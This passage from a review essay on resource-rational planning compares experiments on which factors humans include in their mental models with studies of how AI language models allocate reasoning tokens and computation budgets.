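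Ho and colleagues compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors. Two came from standard search methods that plan with the whole maze and notice obstacles only as a side effect of examining promising routes. Others were based on whether an obstacle was close to a narrow passage, or on how far it was from the start, the goal or the walls. Adding value-guided construal to a model that already included all ten improved the predictions of all nine measures. By itself, it was the best or second-best predictor of each measure.

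These experiments are good evidence that people plan with narrow models and mostly leave out the right things, but weaker evidence about how people treat factors that are only just worth including, where the two views about breadth differ. If a plan ignores an obstacle in its way, the dot can get stuck behind it, so an obstacle that matters at all often matters far more than the one-move penalty for including it. The experiments also never varied the stakes. In the first, each maze paid a bonus of 10 cents.

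### How the layout affects what people include

Value-guided construal applies the same penalty for including any object, wherever it is. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues found in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* that an object's position matters too. They reanalysed the awareness ratings from the first two maze experiments and tested 35 more people in a laboratory. These people had six seconds to study each maze before it disappeared, and an eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre.

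People who were very aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its closest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles furthest from it, even after allowing for how useful each obstacle was. An irrelevant obstacle could therefore get into someone's model because it was next to a relevant one, and a relevant obstacle was more likely to be left out if it was among irrelevant ones.

People also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. This effect was small but appeared in all three datasets. Grouping the obstacles at the top or bottom had no consistent effect. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues attribute the difference to people finding it easier to focus their attention on one side of what they see than to pick out useful objects on both sides.

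They added this to the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted importance with that of any neighbours within three squares, as though attention were a spotlight covering them together. The new version predicted awareness better in all three datasets. In the laboratory group, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

People's ratings of their own awareness seem to be a reasonable guide to what they planned with. The obstacles they rated highest were usually also the ones that other groups recalled correctly (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76).

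The rule about factors could explain these results if adding an object took less effort when it was near one already in the model. A planner might then rationally include a few useless objects near those already included. But some people concentrated on one side of the maze even when relevant obstacles were on both, and they did so consistently across mazes, which looks more like habit than calculation.

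Departures from the ideal construal did little visible harm to people's decisions in these easy mazes. The laboratory group solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with only small detours. They were faster in mazes where the theory explained less of their awareness, perhaps because the layout affected both their speed and what they noticed.

### Adding objects when a simulation meets them

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Tony Chen and colleagues propose a simpler process than checking every combination of obstacles. They argue that calculating the exact value of a construal requires simulating the full task, which takes more effort than including everything. In their model, the planner starts simulating before deciding what to include.

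For a maze, it works as follows:

1. Start with only the dot, the goal and the central wall.
2. Find a promising route to the goal through this nearly empty maze.
3. Imagine moving one step along the route, then look at the real maze to see whether anything blocks the next step.
4. If an obstacle is there, add it to the model and find a new route from the current position.
5. Let obstacles that haven't mattered for a while fade from memory.
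6. Repeat from step 3 until the imagined dot reaches the goal.

The choice of route is partly random, so different runs can add different obstacles. The average over many runs gives the predicted chance that people represent each obstacle.

In the living room example, when the coffee table blocks the way around the couch, a planner that judged the objects one at a time would add neither to its construal. A just-in-time planner imagines taking the direct route, meets the couch and adds it. It then imagines going around the couch, meets the table, adds that too and finds the clear route. If the table is in a far corner, the simulation never reaches it and the planner leaves it out. The planner gets the best construal in both arrangements without calculating the value of either object.

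A just-in-time planner can also miss things. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but an obstacle blocks one of them further on. A planner that calculated values would always represent that obstacle, but a just-in-time planner represents it only if it happens to try the blocked route. Adding objects only as it encounters them usually keeps its model small. In 40 randomly generated mazes, it included fewer objects on average than value-guided construal did.

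Chen and colleagues also scored several methods on the length of the route they found, the amount of searching they did and the number of objects they represented. The just-in-time method did best under most weightings of these measures. When searching carried a large penalty and representing objects a small one, it was better to include every object from the start, because a just-in-time planner has to search again whenever it meets an obstacle.

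To see which theory describes people better, Chen and colleagues first reanalysed the maze experiments. They then ran a task in which people saw a picture of a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted where it would land. Afterwards, people said which of two positions an obstacle had been in. In the main version, with 220 people, both theories did well.

A second version, with 50 people, included two kinds of obstacle for which the theories make opposite predictions. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles but would have landed in the same place without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but hitting them changed where it landed. A planner that calculated values would ignore the obstacles that made no difference and represent the ones that might. People had better memory for the obstacles that made no difference, as the just-in-time theory predicts.

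| What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled obstacles in a maze | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered obstacles, main mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered obstacles, mazes with important distant ones | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recalled obstacles in the ball task | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recalled obstacles chosen to separate the theories | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The figures are correlations between each theory's predictions and what people did. For the last row, Chen and colleagues kept the settings from the earlier ball experiment, without refitting either theory to the new results.

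People might remember an obstacle only because they looked at it while following the imaginary ball. To test this, Chen and colleagues told 100 people that the ball would pass through obstacles of one colour. People remembered these obstacles less well than solid ones in the same positions, mainly when the obstacle was early in the ball's path. Another test swapped the entrance and exit of a teleporter, which changed the ball's path but left the scene looking almost the same. People recalled obstacles on the ball's path 69% of the time and did no better than chance on the other obstacles.

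People may therefore approximate the rule about which factors to include without estimating what any factor is worth. This works in these tasks because an object matters only if the dot or ball gets close to it, and people can check the scene whenever they like. A person planning a career or a company's budget can't look at the next step to see what is in the way. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could search memory or imagination in a similar way, and that in familiar places they may also use what they have learned about which landmarks matter.

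### Causes that people leave out

When the factors aren't visible, people often leave out ones they know about. Icard and Goodman discuss experiments from 2011 by Fernbach and colleagues, in which people estimated how likely an effect was given one of its causes. The participants routinely ignored the other possible causes, so their estimates were too low. Someone making this mistake might judge how likely a dehydrated patient is to have a headache as though nothing else could cause one.

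When people reasoned from an effect back to a cause, they did take account of the number and strength of other possible causes. This took longer than predicting an effect from a cause, and the time depended on the number of alternatives, which suggests that people considered each one. Later work suggests that the difference between predicting effects and inferring causes doesn't come from limits on memory.

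Icard and Goodman's explanation is that people ignore alternative causes more in prediction than in diagnosis because doing so usually leads to larger errors in diagnosis. They measured the error with Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged it over many possible strengths of the two causes. The average was 0.36 for prediction. For diagnosis, it was 0.92 if the effect had a 5% chance of happening by itself, and 1.74 if that chance was 1%.

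The case is weaker if the planner only makes a yes-or-no guess and gets a reward of 1 for being right. For a planner that calculates the probabilities accurately, Icard and Goodman report an average loss of 0.174 in prediction and 0.378 in diagnosis. The diagnosis figure can't be right, because the average loss can't exceed 0.25 when all starting probabilities of the cause are equally common. If the effect also never happens by itself, the loss in diagnosis is about 0.18, almost the same as in prediction. For a planner that bases its guess on a single imagined case, Icard and Goodman find that neglect does more harm in prediction. So whether people's neglect is efficient depends on what they use the answer for and how they reach it.

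People also ignore alternative causes in particular cases where this makes their predictions badly wrong. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may decide what to consider based on the general type of question, rather than working it out for each case.

A just-in-time process might produce the same pattern for a different reason. Someone who starts from dehydration and imagines its effects has no reason to think of stress, while someone who starts from a headache and looks for its causes will think of both. On this account, people would leave alternative causes out of their predictions because simulating forward from one cause doesn't lead to the others, however much those others matter.

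### Whether higher stakes widen the model

The rule about factors predicts that people will include more of them when the stakes are higher. Raising the stakes could make people put in more effort, consider more factors or make better decisions, and these don't have to go together. Someone can spend an extra minute rechecking the same two factors, or think of a new one and misjudge it.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) varied the reward for simple visual judgements. In one task, people judged whether a display contained 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. The displays look nearly the same, so accuracy gives some indication of how attentive a person was.

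If people weigh the reward against the effort of looking, raising the reward can't make them less accurate, for the same reason that higher stakes never lead the best planner to a less valuable model. Dean and Neligh found that people adjusted their attention to the reward as the theory requires.

The results didn't fit the most common version of rational inattention, in which the penalty for attention is proportional to the amount of information gained. In that version, the chance of a correct answer to this task must be

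1/(1 + e^(−x/λ))

where x is the reward and λ is the penalty per unit of information. One result then fixes all the others. Someone who is right 55% of the time for 5 points should be right 83% of the time for 40 points, 94% for 70 and 98% for 95. The same version implies that telling 49 balls from 51 is no harder than telling 1 from 99. Dean and Neligh's data fitted better with a theory that allows accuracy to respond to rewards in other ways and makes some displays harder to tell apart than others.

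In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) studied problems in which people tend to overlook something or think about it in the wrong way. They tested 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a fairly modest research budget could pay for very high stakes. Each student first worked on one type of problem without pay, then on another type for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, chosen at random. The larger bonus was more than a typical student's monthly income.

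One of the problems is to estimate how likely a 40-year-old woman with a positive test for breast cancer is to have the disease. Of women her age, 1% have it, and the test is positive for 80% of those who do and 9.6% of those who don't. The correct answer is about 7.8%, because so few women have the disease. Someone who ignored the 1% and treated cancer as equally likely to be present or absent would say 89%. The 1% figure is stated in the problem, so including it takes no search.

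Another problem comes close to testing whether people can recognise valuable information. Suppose each of four cards has a shape on one side and a colour on the other, and the visible sides show a circle, a square, red and blue. To check the rule that every card with a circle is red on the other side, a person should turn over the circle and the blue card. People often turn over the red card instead of the blue one, though nothing on the other side of the red card could break the rule.

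The students also answered questions in which an irrelevant number can shift estimates towards it, and puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The cancer and card problems each came in an abstract and a more intuitive form, so there were six tasks in all.

The students took about 40% longer when the bonus was $130 than when it was $1.30. The smaller bonus barely changed their time compared with no pay. In five of the six tasks, the larger bonus had no statistically detectable effect on the number of errors. The exception was the puzzles whose obvious answers were misleading, where scores improved by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task.

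The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. A group of 68 researchers had expected the small bonus to improve performance by 25% on average, and the large one to improve it by another 25%.

Enke and colleagues conclude that in most of these tasks people lacked the right way of looking at the problem and couldn't find it by trying harder. Within each level of pay, students who took longer did hardly any better. Students offered the large bonus were also no more confident in their answers. The students resemble the farmer who had never thought of a dry season, for whom higher stakes made no difference.

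The students might still have included slightly more in their models without making fewer errors. In the cancer problem, an answer earned the bonus only if it was within two percentage points of the correct one. A student who moved from 89% to 40% after noticing how rare the disease is would still have been wrong. However, the large bonus also generally did not reduce the use of well-known shortcuts, which makes such a hidden improvement less likely.

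| Study | Varied the stakes? | Effort | Breadth of the model | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | No | Time spent looking at each obstacle | Awareness, recall and obstacles uncovered | Not the focus |
| Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues | No | Not measured | Awareness | Speed and length of route |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Not measured | Recall | Not analysed |
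| Dean and Neligh | Yes | Inferred from choices | Not measured | Accuracy |
| Enke and colleagues | Yes | Response time | Not measured directly | Accuracy |

None of these experiments varied the stakes and measured breadth at the same time. The maze task could do both if some mazes paid 10 cents and others paid $10. The rule predicts that people would also include obstacles that matter only slightly when planning for the $10 mazes. If including an obstacle saves half a move, doing so isn't worthwhile at the original stakes but becomes worthwhile once they more than double.

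A just-in-time planner would add obstacles only if the larger reward led it to imagine more routes, and some of the added obstacles would be useless. If one in ten imagined routes runs into a particular obstacle, a person who imagines one route has a 10% chance of including it, and a person who imagines ten has a 65% chance, whether or not the obstacle changes their final plan.

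## How AI systems weigh the value and cost of further thought

In AI systems, as in people, thinking longer is different from considering more factors. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can count these tokens, so most experiments measure how much reasoning a system does and whether it helps, but the count doesn't show which factors the system considers.

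### Paying for a richer set of rules

Li and colleagues come closest to testing the rule about factors, because their learner must pay before it can use rules with a second threshold to predict the labels of numbers. They worked out the best choices, then measured how closely several AI systems followed them.

Li and colleagues first trained small Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on this task alone. Some networks learned by imitating the best policy, while others learned only from their total score minus what they had paid. Both kinds scored within 0.04 to 0.09 nats per episode of the best policy. A simple program that expanded whenever the evidence against the current rules passed a fixed level fell short by 1.19 nats, and still by 0.42 when they tuned that level separately for every combination of price and horizon.

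They also measured how strongly each learner responded to the price and the horizon, with the best policy scoring 1 for both. The small Transformers scored 0.91 to 0.96 for the price and 0.95 to 1.07 for the horizon, but they were worse at using the cheaper option of recording an exception. In episodes with a real exception, the network trained only on its score recorded the exception without also expanding 9% of the time, compared with 41% for the best policy.

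A planner can therefore learn to follow the rule from rewards alone, at least with a lot of practice on one small task. General-purpose language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did much worse. They were given the past labels, the price and the horizon, but made almost the same choice whatever the labels were. In each of the four versions of one model, OLMo 3 Instruct, the chance of expanding differed by at most one percentage point between sequences that needed the richer rules and sequences that didn't.

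At 53% to 65% of the points where the best policy would expand, the models' label predictions had already moved towards those of the richer rule in response to the odd labels. But ten of the thirteen models never chose to expand at any of these points.

Li and colleagues then added the expected gain per step to the prompt. All the models became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but eleven of them barely responded to the price or the horizon. A gain of 0.2 per step adds up to 1 over five remaining steps and 8 over forty, yet these models responded similarly to both cases. Three models could also reason before answering, and they weighed the stated gain against the price and the horizon in roughly the right proportions. However, when the prompt left out the gain, only one of the three finished its reasoning within the token limit, and its choices still didn't follow the price.

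So these models could compare a gain with a cost, but they had to be given the gain. They are small by current standards. A model with 32 billion parameters took some account of the stated gain without reasoning, but it couldn't tell from the labels when expanding was worthwhile either. It is not yet known whether much larger models can.

The pattern of the predictions may explain part of the failure. If the odd labels point to a second threshold at 14, a learner considering that possibility should change its predictions only for numbers above 14. The language models also changed their predictions for much lower numbers, as a learner would if it knew only rules with one threshold and concluded that the threshold had moved. They adjusted a one-threshold model when they needed one that allowed a second threshold.

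Training can also take a possibility out of a model. Li and colleagues took small Transformers trained on data in which a quarter of the sequences followed the richer rules, and trained them for another 20,000 steps on sequences that never did. The networks then made predictions as though the richer rules had a prior probability of about 1 in 25 million, and began to use those rules seven steps later than a learner with the original prior would. Another 2,000 steps of training on the original data reversed the change. A system like this can leave out a factor because it was missing from recent training, regardless of how useful the factor would be now.

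### Dividing a budget among several problems

Most tests give a language model one problem at a time. When several problems share a token limit, the model should use more tokens where they would add most to the total payoff. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each worth a stated number of points, with one token limit for the whole exam. The seven models were two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, three sizes of Qwen3, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4.

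| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

The figures are correlations with the number of tokens a model used on each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens towards the end. In the 20-question exams, the five models that Fan and colleagues ran on their own machines did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

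A low correlation between tokens spent and points could be consistent with good planning, since some valuable questions are easy and need few tokens. Fan and colleagues therefore ranked the questions by points per token, using the number of tokens each model had used on the question alone. In ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on had a 59% overlap with the top-ranked questions, which is what chance would produce, and a 76% overlap with the earliest questions. Models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve when working on each one alone with about 41,000 tokens.

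Telling the models to plan their allocation made them spread their tokens more evenly. With 20 questions, the share of questions that the five models worked on rose from 40% to 54%, but they matched their effort to the points no better than before. Their habit of working in order lowered their scores most when the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models then scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than on the same questions with the easiest first.

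In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on stronger models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each contest had six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The six problems shared a budget of 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit, and the models worked with or without tools. This gives 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool access.

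Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels. From the success rates, they calculated the best way to divide each contest's budget. This division beat the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations and tied it in the other. Without tools, the difference averaged 1.16 correct answers out of six.

No planner could match this standard while working, because it uses the results of trying every problem at every level. It is an upper limit, like the expected value of perfect information, and is probably a little too high because it favours whichever levels happened to do well in five runs. Splitting the budget equally is a fairer comparison. With the larger budget and no tools, the equal split beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). This comparison still favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved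 if any separate run solved it within a sixth of the budget.

The best evidence that the models could have done better comes from two simple rules that Wang and colleagues gave to three of them. The first required a brief attempt at every problem before taking a second step on any of them. The second added a limit on repeated checks of an answer that hadn't changed. At least one of the rules beat the model's own allocation in six of the nine combinations of model and subject.

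Both rules helped all three models in programming, where a model can run its code and quickly see whether more work would be useful. The first rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, where a brief attempt reveals less, the rules sometimes lowered the score.

With the small budget, most of the models used it up on some problems and missed others they could have solved. With the larger budget, they more often gave up partway through a problem they had solved when it was the only one. General ability, measured by a combination of more than fifty benchmarks, didn't predict how well a model divided its budget. Models with similar scores differed about as much in how well they did this as models with quite different scores.

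Neither study includes more recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on them.

### Systems that allocate computation well

Training can make a language model economical on single problems. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, introduced a training reward based on the value of computation:

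reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ · log(length)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of the correct answer. The last term is a penalty for length, where length is the number of tokens and γ was 0.1. If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the benefit is 0.59 in natural logarithms. Using 100 tokens then gives a penalty of 0.46 and a reward of 0.13, while using 1,000 tokens gives a penalty of 0.69 and a reward of −0.10.

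De Sabbata and colleagues had each model write four chains of reasoning for every training question, then trained it on the one with the highest reward. Three small models learned to use 20% to 37% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered 64.4% of questions correctly with an average of 96 tokens. When trained with a similar method that rewarded only correct answers, it answered 63.9% correctly with an average of 120 tokens.

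A model trained in this way relies on a habit that used computation efficiently on the training questions, rather than calculating the value of a computation when it answers. De Sabbata and colleagues chose the penalty for computation, which determined what counted as efficient. Every training question had the same importance, so the training wouldn't teach the model to think longer when the stakes were higher.

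The planner in *DeepJEPA* predicts the results of its actions and can refine each predicted step up to four times. On five control tasks, refining every step four times was never better on average than refining each step once. When the planner chose how often to refine each step, it averaged 1.00 to 1.26 refinements. It matched the best fixed number on one task and beat it on the other four. The largest improvement was on a task with three cubes, where the success rate rose from 74.0% to 77.3%. This evidence is modest, because the improvement amounts to five more successes in 150 attempts and comes from the best setting the researchers found.

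The program used most of its extra refinements when it imagined touching or pushing an object, which is where a small error can change which plan looks best. A simple condition shows why most other refinements are useless. At each stage, the planner keeps the plans with the lowest predicted costs and drops the rest. The refinement can't change which plans it keeps if

2 · (largest change in any plan's cost) < gap

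where the gap is the difference in cost between the best plan dropped and the worst plan kept. If the gap is 0.4 and the refinement changes no plan's cost by more than 0.1, the same plans survive. The prediction may be more accurate, but it makes no difference to the next stage of the search.

A separate process can also decide what a language model computes next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a controller and a set of workers. The agent has a limited number of calls to the language model, including the controller's own. The controller summarises what the work so far has established, lists possible next steps, and judges which is worth the calls it would use, given how many remain. It then assigns that step to one or more workers.

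In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, after reading the full history of the run. The scores are the average percentage of hidden tests the rebuilt program passed.

| Calls allowed | GPT-5.5, with controller | GPT-5.5, single-call choices | Claude Opus 4.8, with controller | Claude Opus 4.8, single-call choices |
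|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64.1 | about 64 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| 1,200 | 71.5 | 63.7 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

With the small budget, the controller's deliberation used calls needed for the work, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than with the simpler agent. With the large budget, the deliberation helped more than the lost calls hurt. The simpler agent with GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of the larger budget, so its problem was stopping too early. At the largest budgets, the controller improved results in all 12 combinations of model and test. But it differed from the simpler agent in its memory and summaries as well as its staged decisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of weighing options against the resources they use.

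This agent also shows how a planner can have access to a lot of information while working from a narrow model. On the longest mathematical proofs, the simpler agent's history grew to more than a million characters. The controller's summary stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands of characters, and the controller looked up earlier results from storage when it needed them.

The strongest result concerns the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested language models on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them on one processor for up to 40 hours of computing, and the model interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt at each problem.

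Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, Claude Opus 5.5 would need about 17. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on this measure has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

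Each experiment in *TasteVal* uses computing time to gain information, so doing well requires good judgement about which information is worth having. The test reveals little about how a model rations its own thinking, because Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the computing time used by experiments, and a model could generate any number of tokens within 120 hours. They also designed the problems to give quick and clear feedback. Such feedback also explains why simple scheduling rules were most useful in *R³-Bench*, so language models may judge the value of further work best when the results of earlier work come back quickly.

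### When more computation makes decisions worse

Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility assumes that a planner correctly uses what it learns. Agents built from language models often violate this assumption, because the same model proposes an action and evaluates the alternatives. If the model's interpretation of the situation is wrong, further thought can build on the same mistake.

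Many systems do extra computation when the model is uncertain about what to write next, assuming that it helps most then. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra computation directly, using six tasks and three small models. They repeatedly ran an agent from the same point, both with its first choice of action and with the action it chose after extra computation, such as simulating several options. In a fact-checking task, uncertainty correlated with benefit from extra computation in Llama-3.1-8B (0.43) but with harm in Phi-3.5-mini (−0.16).

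Li, Huang and colleagues explain the reversal by two sources of uncertainty. An agent may be uncertain because it has several good options, in which case comparing them helps, or because it lacks information it needs, in which case simulating more options only produces more guesses. To test this, they added the relevant evidence to the prompt in a question-answering task. The correlation between uncertainty and benefit rose from −0.04 to 0.31, as the explanation predicts.

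Adding computation could lower success rates substantially. With Qwen3-4B, one method for the fact-checking task used 16 times as much computation as the plain agent but succeeded 32.2% of the time, compared with 37.0%. In a crafting game, the plain agent succeeded 29.8% of the time, and every method of adding computation lowered this to between 16.3% and 23.3%.

Li, Huang and colleagues' method uses trials to learn when extra computation helps in each setting. Of the methods they compared, it had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 cases. It also produced the 23.3% figure, so in the crafting game even that agent should have done no extra computation.

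Some of the apparent harm from further thought comes from how a system handles the results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three programs for each task and then choose the best. This scored 8.6 percentage points lower than writing one program, but the judging stage sometimes returned no choice, which counted as a failure. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Writing two programs and keeping whichever passed more of the sample tests gained 31 correct answers and lost none.

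Errors are harder to repair when actions can't be undone. In tasks that involved operating apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 48.7% of the time when it worked straight through. Its success rate fell to 34.4% when it also reviewed its progress after every two steps.

Extra thinking can also make no difference. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher effort setting, and its score changed by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to 0.7).

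A planner that judged the value of further thought well would give up when progress seemed unlikely. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for this behavior in earlier data from people and six open-weight reasoning models. Visual puzzles that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length.

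A test of intuitive reasoning gave a similar pattern. On a test of relational reasoning, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups, though each model made only five to eight errors. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data can't show how a model's chance of success changes as it continues. Persistence might be sensible if a few extra successes justify many long failures. Wang proposes settling this by giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same puzzle.

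### Who sets the price

A person who gives up on a puzzle saves time for other things, but a language model has no comparable reason to stop unless someone gives it one. If training rewards only correct answers, an extra token is worth producing whenever it has any chance of helping, so a model trained this way will probably produce long outputs even on problems it fails to solve.

Developers can set the penalty for further thought during training, as De Sabbata and colleagues did with γ. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (*Learning When to Think*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. The reward made each choice worthwhile at a different length, and each had its own token limit. The model learned to sort problems by difficulty, and it used 76% fewer tokens on school mathematics problems it had not trained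 on.

Unlike a penalty on each token, a token limit lets a model use tokens without penalty up to the limit and then allows no more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports results for six models that could normally use up to 256,000 tokens but were given limits of between 1,000 and 32,000. Tight limits substantially lowered their accuracy in mathematics, though models that normally reasoned briefly lost less. A limit on each question also stays the same however important the question is, so it can cut off thinking worth far more than the tokens it would use.

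Users influence the price too, by choosing a model and often an effort setting. Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $1.20. Suppose another 10,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. With Claude Opus 5.5, the extra tokens cost 20 cents, so they are worth buying if a correct answer is worth more than $20. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the threshold is $1.20.

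Having a cheap model think more can cost more and give less accurate answers than using a better model. On the mathematics problems in this study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 95% correctly in a single attempt, at about 10 cents per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 87% by writing three answers and choosing among them, at about 18 cents. In programming, however, a single attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5, with 99% correct for 1.3 cents compared with 93% for 2.8 cents.

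Different parties therefore hold the information needed for the rule. The user knows what a good answer is worth, the provider sets the token price, and the model has the best evidence of whether its reasoning is making progress. Telling the model the stakes doesn't guarantee that they will affect its reasoning. Fan and colleagues stated how many points each question was worth, but this had little effect on their models' behavior.

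This arrangement also makes cheaper computing less likely to lead an AI system to model more factors. If a provider halves the price of a token, a system with the same training, token limit and effort setting will reason for as long as before. It will think more only if a developer retrains it with a smaller penalty, someone raises the limit, or a user chooses a higher setting. Even then, it may use the extra tokens to recheck factors it already included.
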